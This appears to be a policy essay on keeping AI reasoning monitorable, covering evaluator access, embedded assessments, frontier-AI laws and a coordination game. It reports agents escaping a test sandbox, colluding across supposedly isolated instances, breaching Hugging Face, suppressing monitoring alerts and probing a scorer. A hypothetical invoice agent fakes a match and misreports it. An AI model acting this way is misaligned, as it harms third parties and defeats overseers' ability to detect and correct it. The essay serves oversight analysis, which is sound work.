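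The third reason for hiding a model's reasoning is the Frontier Model Forum's worry that companies would train models to make published reasoning look presentable. Hiding the reasoning helps keep it candid, and therefore useful to the developer, but prevents anyone else from using it.

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to match invoices to purchase orders. The agent can't find one of the orders, and writes in its reasoning that it will reuse the number of a similar one. In its summary, it lists the invoice as matched, and the number in the ledger looks valid. The developer's monitor could flag the remark in the reasoning, but the firm never sees that remark, so it has to rely on the developer to monitor the agent and pass on the warning.

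Summaries can also hide a general decline in how readable a model's reasoning is. If the reasoning drifts into private shorthand, a good summariser may still turn it into fluent English. Davies and Bearman expect that the first outside sign of a move to latent reasoning will be that readable reasoning disappears from the interfaces approved developers use. Someone who sees only summaries might notice the move much later, or not at all.

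These reasons are much weaker when access is confidential, so Davies and Bearman ask companies to show raw reasoning only to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and embedded evaluators.

### What selected testers get

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that several organisations testing the company's models before release had read the models' chains of thought directly. This let them look for deliberate underperformance and scheming that might not show up anywhere else.

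OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts with testers, which required them to submit any publication for written approval. The contracts classified the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with any work the tester produced by using them. A tester who found that an unreleased model was hiding its plans could not have announced this without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that it never made payment depend on the results. Several critical findings appeared under these terms, but readers could not know what OpenAI had refused to approve.

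The terms were similar in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw chain of thought through its API. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text.

METR had broader access earlier that year. For its pilot frontier risk assessment, which covered February and March, the participating developers shared internal models, including their raw reasoning, under agreed terms. Davies and Bearman cite this as a precedent. It shows that developers can let outsiders read the reasoning of unreleased models, at least when several agree to do so together. METR also sent developers a questionnaire about their key safety claims, and OpenAI updated its answers for the June evaluation.

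In its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, as quoted by Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind says it may grant access to "raw chain-of-thought traces to bound latent capabilities", meaning to set an upper limit on what the model might be able to do. It would grant access only if this were proportionate to a specific assurance objective. That condition is reasonable, but Google DeepMind would presumably judge what was proportionate. Evaluators also can't always name their objective before reading the traces, so those looking for unexpected behaviour might find it hard to qualify.

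Anthropic has been especially cautious about sharing architecture. It says it would "generally seek" to tell external evaluators about a model's architecture if this were "highly relevant" to assessing risk, but warns of a high risk that such information would leak by accident. The warning is fair, because a design idea may fit into one sentence, as the reports about Astra's recurrent depth did, while a million pages of reasoning would be hard to leak by accident. But an evaluator who sees the reasoning without the architecture could miss a change that will soon let the model write out less of its reasoning.

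### The Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows the value of raw reasoning to outsiders and the danger of nobody reading it in time. According to OpenAI's August technical report, its agents broke out of a cyber evaluation and into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning but didn't discover until 20 July that they had probably carried out the attack.

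OpenAI had a system for monitoring chains of thought, but it wasn't running on this activity. The company later replayed the records through its expanded monitoring. Business Today reported that the replay raised an alert at a point in the records about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI built the expanded system after it knew about the attack, so the replay was an easier test than an unexpected attack will be. A September incident is better evidence. When a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network service, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Both accounts come from OpenAI.

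After the attack, OpenAI invited in two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says they had two days on site at first, and six in total after OpenAI invited them back twice. They reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

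Records of the agents' commands could have shown which systems they entered, but inferring their motive from those records alone would have been much harder. The motive matters because a company that thinks its agents wanted the answers will restrict access to the answers, which may do little about agents that are curious about the scorer. Greenblatt made a similar point when the news about Astra's design broke, saying that without written reasoning to check, the agents might have been able to mislead the investigators.

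The investigators had access to the text but not enough time to read it all. If three people worked eight-hour days for all six days on site, they had 144 hours between them. Each would have had to read almost 500 messages and files an hour, before starting on the agents' private reasoning. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. Greenblatt said the results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Mother Jones concludes that the study was not exactly complete. That is true, and the investigators said so themselves, but they still learned a good deal that nobody outside OpenAI could otherwise have known.

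In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues that the usual outside test, run on a finished model shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may do serious damage inside a company long before its release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and a tester who has only the model can't examine those. Apollo concluded that outside testers need to work inside the companies, with access equivalent to an employee's.

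### The pledges of September 2026

By then two companies had promised roughly that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Zvi describes this as a pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day to match it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

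In October, METR suggested a workable meaning for the phrase. It said independent experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code and the company's simulation tools. An employee who studies misalignment can usually read colleagues' messages about the work, ask anyone a question and investigate unexpected results. The standard doesn't require a company to open every file to its evaluators, since such an employee may have no access to payroll or to another team's unreleased product.

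Anthropic's record by December is mixed. Its position on architecture, given in an update on independent evaluators that Davies and Bearman cite, falls somewhat below this standard because outside evaluators, unlike its own researchers, have to show that a design is highly relevant before they learn about it. But on 5 November METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development, and NPR reports that the assessment alarmed people in the field. An evaluator with very shallow access would have struggled to write it. It is less clear whether the work counts as embedding under the September pledge, or how much progress Anthropic's other evaluators have made.

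### OpenAI's four agreements

More is known about OpenAI's arrangements, because the company and its assessors have published many of the terms. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in reading models' internal states.

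| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months assessing whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Selected models and checkpoints (versions saved during training), training data, rewards, available reasoning, approved staff |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, attempts from training and testing, and monitoring records, all for that run |
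| Transluce | Spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal states to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo's work bears most directly on monitorability. It will assess the claim that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion, and whether training gave models an incentive to make such attempts. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Apollo will receive the relevant code and the results of training runs, including rewards and whatever reasoning is available. By comparing the rewards with the reasoning, its researchers might be able to spot cases where the reasoning had influenced a grader's scores,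 the kind of fault OpenAI had needed to find for itself, but only in the runs and periods that the agreement covers.

Within its assignment, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments on the chosen run, including searches for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed, since METR wanted to survey misalignment broadly. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors, following a recent stress test, without settling its scope. That assessment could be valuable. Davies and Bearman cite METR's earlier attempt to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring as an example of outside testing that exposed gaps in coverage.

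Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its access most fully. Transluce's staff were to start in early December, after OpenAI had reviewed and approved each of them. They can examine at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI. They can request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the devices and workspace.

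Goodfire's role looks least like independent assessment. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it also plans to publish what it learns. Zvi says this seems a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public little basis for judging whether OpenAI kept a promise.

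### What the assessors may publish

The new agreements improve on the 2025 contracts in one important respect, which is control over publication. Under the excerpts of the 2025 contracts, OpenAI had to approve a publication before it could appear. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, and OpenAI has the right to see it in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo will publish two reports on similar terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

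Both groups can also tell readers when a restriction has affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the deal. This right gives readers some protection against a misleading report. If OpenAI withheld the data for one of Apollo's four claims, Apollo could say that it couldn't judge that claim. Readers would then know not to take its silence as approval, though they still wouldn't know what the data contained.

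Apollo can't publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee mentioned that a grader had read the model's reasoning in a training run, and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limited its conclusions. To publish the fact that the grader had read the reasoning, Apollo would have to find evidence in records that OpenAI had agreed to share.

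Transluce also can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, a restriction that may matter more than any redaction. Apollo had argued in September that some of the worst risks arise in those models, long before release. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access. So a body with some authority over the company would learn of a serious problem in an internal model, but Transluce's published report would not disclose it to customers, competitors or legislators.

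### The case that OpenAI fell short

Transluce says that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". This statement is especially credible because Transluce had just negotiated the terms and had reason to describe them favorably.

The restrictions on talking to people have drawn the most criticism. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing", but that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to them at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

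A company-approved list of interviewees can hide a problem even if nobody intends it to. Suppose ten of a company's 1,000 technical staff know about a faulty grader, and the company approves 30 people for interviews without knowing about the fault. If the choice is unrelated to the fault, there is about a 74% chance that none of the 30 knows about it. Choosing people who work on graders would improve the odds, but the evaluators would have to know to look there. A company that knew about the fault could leave those ten people off the list.

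Mother Jones objects to OpenAI's control over the whole arrangement, including its power to set different terms for each assessor. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. These can all be good reasons, but an evaluator who can't see the withheld material will often find it hard to tell whether they justify withholding it.

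Zvi's most damaging point may be that none of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator could learn a great deal about how OpenAI's models behave without checking whether the company keeps its promise to keep training pressure off the models' reasoning.

According to Zvi, OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. All three see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, was a lead author on the 2025 joint paper on monitorability. He recalls watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access. "Nobody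 had a good answer," he wrote. The former employees have a dispute with OpenAI, and the company may have been right to dismiss them. Even so, the dismissals may make current employees slower to speak to an evaluator.

### The case that it is a first phase

In its defence, OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors get some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code, model checkpoints and monitoring systems. OpenAI also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September. The accord asks for independent assessments of safety controls but sets a lower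 standard than Altman had.

This defence has some merit. A year earlier, outside testers mostly worked on models that were close to release, and needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. Now some can examine training records and unreleased models from inside the company, and can announce what it refused to show them. It is also reasonable for OpenAI to be cautious about Slack, where staff may discuss customers' secrets, security weaknesses and each other. Even Zvi, who says clearly that the pledge remains unmet, thinks the four choices are good and the investigations valuable, and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do any of this.

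The agreements give some reason to expect broader access. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and deeper access, though they have not finalised the details. It would also cover how test results influence model release decisions, which is closer to checking the company's conduct. Apollo called its own pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

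On balance, the critics are right about the pledge, and OpenAI is right that the programme is worth having. Altman promised a level of access, and two months later OpenAI offered less. Evaluators would have to wait until the following year for permission to read the company's messages, which new employees presumably don't. OpenAI calls the programme a first phase, which explains the shortfall but doesn't fulfil the pledge, and Zvi notes that the announcement didn't mention the pledge at all. The explanation would have been much easier to believe if OpenAI had set a date for giving evaluators the promised access.

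In early December, Transluce's six weeks were just due to begin, and Apollo had not said when its four months would start. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding on whether OpenAI's models might act against their users, or whether the company's safeguards would detect it.

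## Laws that hold companies to published promises

Apollo Research and Transluce could negotiate with OpenAI over access and tell readers what it refused, but they couldn't make it honour Altman's pledge. A voluntary promise becomes enforceable when a law sets a consequence for breaking it.

A law can require companies to publish a safety framework and then follow it. Older consumer law also forbids companies to mislead the public, so a false claim about a safety practice may be illegal even if the practice is optional. A company can also accept terms from a public authority. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General's Office said it had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety when it restructured. The newsletter Shopifreaks, summarising a Politico report in *California attorney general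 Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), said the agreement was binding and provided for an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

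The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a model evading its developer's control. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. The one closest to monitorability is the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The law doesn't set a standard that the approach has to meet.

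When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may put this summary in a system card. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance with its framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

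That exemption would matter in a case like the accidental grading at Anthropic. In February 2026, after SB 53 took effect, the company gave an assurance about how it had trained Claude Opus 4.6. To use the exemption, Anthropic would have to show that the assurance was reasonable as well as sincere. It seems sincere, but whether it was reasonable is less clear, because Redwood Research estimated that a few hours of checking should have revealed the fault. A regulator would have to show that the error was material, which may be difficult because Anthropic relied so little on chain-of-thought monitoring. No authority is known to have raised the matter.

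The Attorney General enforces SB 53, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Before passing the bill, legislators added the good-faith exemption, removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

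New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). After amendments, it closely follows California's law. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 provides for the independent audits that California dropped.

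The central duty in the European Union's AI Act applies regardless of what a company has promised. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public or the market. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

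Companies can use a voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks signatories to write a framework, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and proceed with a model only if its risks are within that level. They must explain their reasoning in a report to the Commission's AI Office. The risks they must assess include loss of control.

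The last item in the Code's list of possible safety measures covers emerging measures, "such as for achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning". A signatory must choose safety measures that are adequate for the risk, but they don't have to include chain-of-thought transparency.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the companies that signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

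### A release after a fall in monitorability

A hypothetical case shows how these laws would apply to a drop in monitorability. A large developer tests how often its monitor catches hidden sabotage and finds that the rate has fallen from 90% with its previous model to 40% with its new one. The company publishes both figures in its system card and releases the model. Its framework describes how it monitors models but sets no minimum detection rate.

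A second version of the example differs only in that the framework includes a promise not to release any model that scores below 70%. The table applies SB 53 to both versions.

| Duty under SB 53 | No minimum in the framework | Minimum of 70% in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework on the required subjects | Met, if it describes an approach to models that get around oversight | Met, on the same condition |
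| Follow the framework | Met, because the score breaks no promise | Broken |
| Summarise risk assessments at release | Met | Met |
| Avoid misleading statements | Met, because the company reported the fall | Met, unless the company also claims to have followed its framework |
| Report critical safety incidents | A poor test score is not an incident | A poor test score is not an incident |

The model is equally hard to monitor in both versions, but only the company that set a minimum has broken the law. The other company might even have been able to leave out the 40% figure. It must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it carries out under its framework, but if the framework doesn't mention the sabotage test, the test may not be part of those assessments. If the company left the figure out, it would still have to avoid misleading readers about its oversight.

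The company with the minimum could also avoid a violation by lowering it. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Suppose the company lowers its minimum to 30% on 1 June and releases the model the next day. On a literal reading, it would be following its current framework and would have until 1 July to publish the new number. The law doesn't specify what counts as a good enough justification, but the company would still have to publish the change.

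New York's law should give the same results from January 2027. The kind of audit Illinois plans would matter most if the company had hidden the 40% figure, because an auditor with access to the test records could find it. But auditors who check only whether a company followed its own framework would find nothing wrong in the first version.

The European rules require more in that version. The company would have to assess whether its weaker monitor made a loss of control more likely, and justify to the AI Office whatever risk remained. It could argue that the new model behaves better than the old one, as OpenAI argued when it released Astra. A good argument would probably make the release lawful, but if the company had made no serious assessment, it could be in breach even though it had never promised a minimum. In the second version, releasing the model at 40% would contradict the company's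 own standard for acceptable risk and make its compliance much harder to defend.

The possible penalties also differ. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be about $1 million for one violation in California and $600 million in Europe.

### Allegations that companies broke their frameworks

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first model it classed as having High cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with that classification, and that OpenAI had released it without adequate ones.

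OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. In the Midas Project's account, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher notes that Zvi and Steven Adler both found the wording clear. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release if it thought they were unclear. That seems fair, since OpenAI wrote the rules and could have amended them.

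Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but didn't say whether it would investigate. No public enforcement action over the model appears to have followed.

Gallagher makes similar allegations about Google and xAI. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. In February 2026, it updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on one reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the earlier model still applied, then said that it had done additional ones that confirmed the update was safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated mode had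 been running on that model all along, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

The xAI case is closer to the hypothetical one because the company had published a number. In August 2025, xAI's framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later, before SB 53 took effect, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A useful minimum for monitorability would therefore have to specify which models it covers, as well as the test and the score.

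### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Authorities have responded much more forcefully to the attack on Hugging Face. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter from several states, complaining that the company had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was really isolated. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, puts the coalition at 15 states. Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversaw it, according to *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* in Tom's Hardware.

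California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran dangerous experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while breaking its own internal policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details about all the incidents it knew of.

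California brought its two claims under older laws, not directly under SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes both. The first relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second treats unsafe testing as a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

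California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against the two named OpenAI organisations, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted every customer a misleading statement reached. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and the court to order changes to the company's practices, and these remedies may matter more than the penalties. Such an order could turn a voluntary measure, such as the monitoring requirement OpenAI adopted in August, into a legal duty.

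California uses evidence about monitorability to support its case. According to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cited OpenAI's report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. No court has ruled on the claims.

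No authority is known to have penalised or sued a company for releasing a model that is harder to monitor, or for breaking a promise about chains of thought. California's lawsuit comes closest, but it concerns whether OpenAI monitored its models and told the truth about doing so. A company could win such a case and still release a model whose reasoning nobody can follow.

Some official activity may be secret. Under SB 53, a company must report a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that suppressed OpenAI's alerts might meet these conditions. But the law exempts these reports from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027.

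### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on what President Trump calls "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as a joint commitment and a statement of principles, under which the companies voluntarily accept "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord also covers external auditors.

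The accord has no legal force, so it would make no difference in either version of the invented case. A signatory could ignore its own 70% minimum without penalty under the accord. The accord might matter indirectly if a company falsely told customers that it followed the principles, because a state could then treat the claim as deceptive. Even then, a court would have to decide whether the company's controls were "robust".

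The Trump administration has also tried to limit the state laws that carry penalties. In December 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to identify state AI laws that conflict with federal policy and challenge them, including in court, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The following March, as Gallagher recounts, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. If Congress agreed, American companies could be left with an unenforceable accord in place of weak but enforceable state laws.

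### Whether enforcement rewards vague promises

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. In the invented case, only the more careful company risks a penalty, so its lawyers might well advise it to delete the minimum.

Anthropic's conduct gives this objection some support. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher says the document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI also wrote a separate document for the new laws. A company can thus keep its more demanding promises out of the document it writes to meet its legal duties.

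This doesn't prove that SB 53 made anyone's promises vaguer. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge from the voluntary policy, it cited competitors and security. The promises about chains of thought were already vague in 2025, before the law existed. A $1 million penalty is too small to explain much about how a company this size words its policies, though fear of lawsuits and bad publicity might.

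Precise promises can pressure companies to judge themselves leniently. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said the original version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic gave in to it. A company with a 70% minimum for monitorability would be similarly tempted to choose an easy test.

The policy writer Dean Ball defends flexible rules because he thinks the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. His argument is strong for monitorability. The AI Security Institute and OpenAI got very different scores when they tested how well Astra controls its reasoning, so a numerical standard written into law today would be partly arbitrary. Enforcing even weak published promises also has some value, because it discourages companies from lying about them and leaves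 a record when the promises change.

The objection is largely right about monitorability, though. SB 53 can hold a company to a minimum standard but gives it no reason to adopt one. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism, calling the law "foundational but limited" and questioning whether rules centred on disclosure are enough for catastrophic risks. Higher penalties alone wouldn't help, because companies would then risk more by making specific promises.

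Gallagher argues that someone other than the companies should write the standards. In American accounting, an expert non-profit body writes the rules under the supervision of a federal regulator, and companies can't choose easier ones. Until a similar body exists for AI, legislators could at least require each company to state a minimum level of monitorability and explain why it is high enough. The company would still choose the level, but it could no longer avoid the risk of a breach by not stating one.

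### Unreadable reasoning as a legal problem

All of these laws depend on someone being able to find out what a model did and why. Two days after California sued OpenAI, Winter and O'Keefe (2026) argued in *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. They say AI companies must not make models more capable at the expense of being able to scrutinise them. They call the Hugging Face attack a conspiracy, a term from criminal law.

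The term "conspiracy" is apt because conspiracy depends on agreement and intent. Courts don't try AI agents, but an agent's reasons can still affect what its developer should be held responsible for. If an agent broke into another company because it misread an instruction, the developer may have written the instruction badly. If the agent understood the limit and planned a way around it, the developer may have ignored evidence that its models do this. The agent's commands could be identical in both cases, so without readable reasoning the developer could more easily claim that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

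This argument has limits. A court can hold a company responsible for a badly secured test environment without knowing how its agents reasoned, and much of California's case is of that kind. Readable reasoning can also be misleading, as when Mythos 5's reasoning contained invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. But investigators can at least check the stated reasons against other evidence.

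Companies may also have fewer duties when they can't read a model's reasoning. SB 53's deadline for reporting an incident starts when the company discovers it, and a company that can't tell a model's deception from an honest mistake may never discover that it has something to report. Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, suspects that this is partly why Astra's design appealed to OpenAI, which was preparing to go public. He admits this is speculation, and OpenAI's decision to publish the decline in monitorability is evidence against it. The incentive exists whatever OpenAI's motives were, and legislators could weaken it by starting the deadline when a company with adequate monitoring would have discovered the incident.

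## Competition and proposals for a shared agreement

Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe keeping models' reasoning readable as a coordination problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept designs that reason in text, but a developer that wants to keep them may still abandon them for fear that a competitor will do so first and gain an advantage.

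The problem's difficulty depends on the monitorability tax. Delaney and colleagues use the term more broadly than OpenAI does, to mean the full cost to a developer of preserving monitorability, and compare that cost with the benefit to society. Their definition would include the savings the developer gave up by rejecting a cheaper design and the customers it lost to a rival that used the design.

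### Why each company is tempted

Suppose there are two companies, A and B. A company that abandons readable reasoning gains 5, because its models become cheaper or more capable. But each company that does this also lowers both companies' results by 3, perhaps because an accident caused by one company's agents would bring new restrictions and lost business to the whole industry. The table gives A's result first.

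| | B preserves | B abandons |
|---|---|---|
| **A preserves** | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| **A abandons** | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 2 if it abandons. It gets 2 instead of 0 if B preserves, and −1 instead of −3 if B abandons. B faces the same payoffs, so both abandon and get −1, although both could have had 0 by preserving. Each abandonment does 6 of harm in total, more than the gain of 5, but the company responsible bears only half the harm. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to the AI companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

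A penalty above 2 removes the incentive to abandon monitorability. With a penalty of 3, a company whose competitor preserves monitorability gets −1 by abandoning it and 0 by preserving it. If the competitor abandons it, the company gets −4 by abandoning it and −3 by preserving it. Both companies therefore preserve it, and neither incurs the penalty.

The fine has to be larger if a company can cheat in secret. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it isn't enough for developers to join an agreement, and that they should also gain more from following its rules than from secretly breaking them. If a cheating company has a one in four chance of being caught, a fine of 3 costs it only 0.75 on average, so cheating is still profitable, and the fine would have to be above 8 to change that.

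Disclosure doesn't change any number in the table. Davies and Bearman hope it would reassure competitors, but that reassurance helps only if someone responds when a company stops preserving monitorability. Suppose the results in the table repeat every year, and B will abandon readable reasoning as soon as it learns that A has. If A abandons it openly, A gains 2 in the first year and loses 1 in each later year, so by the end of the fourth year A is worse off than if it had preserved readable reasoning. If A abandons it secretly, A gains 2 every year until B finds out.

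Prompt disclosure could therefore sustain an agreement, but if B carries out its threat, the agreement ends. A response from customers or a regulator would be better, provided it lowers A's payoff by more than 2. Criticism like that after Astra's release would be enough only if it lowered the company's payoff by that much.

### Which remedy fits

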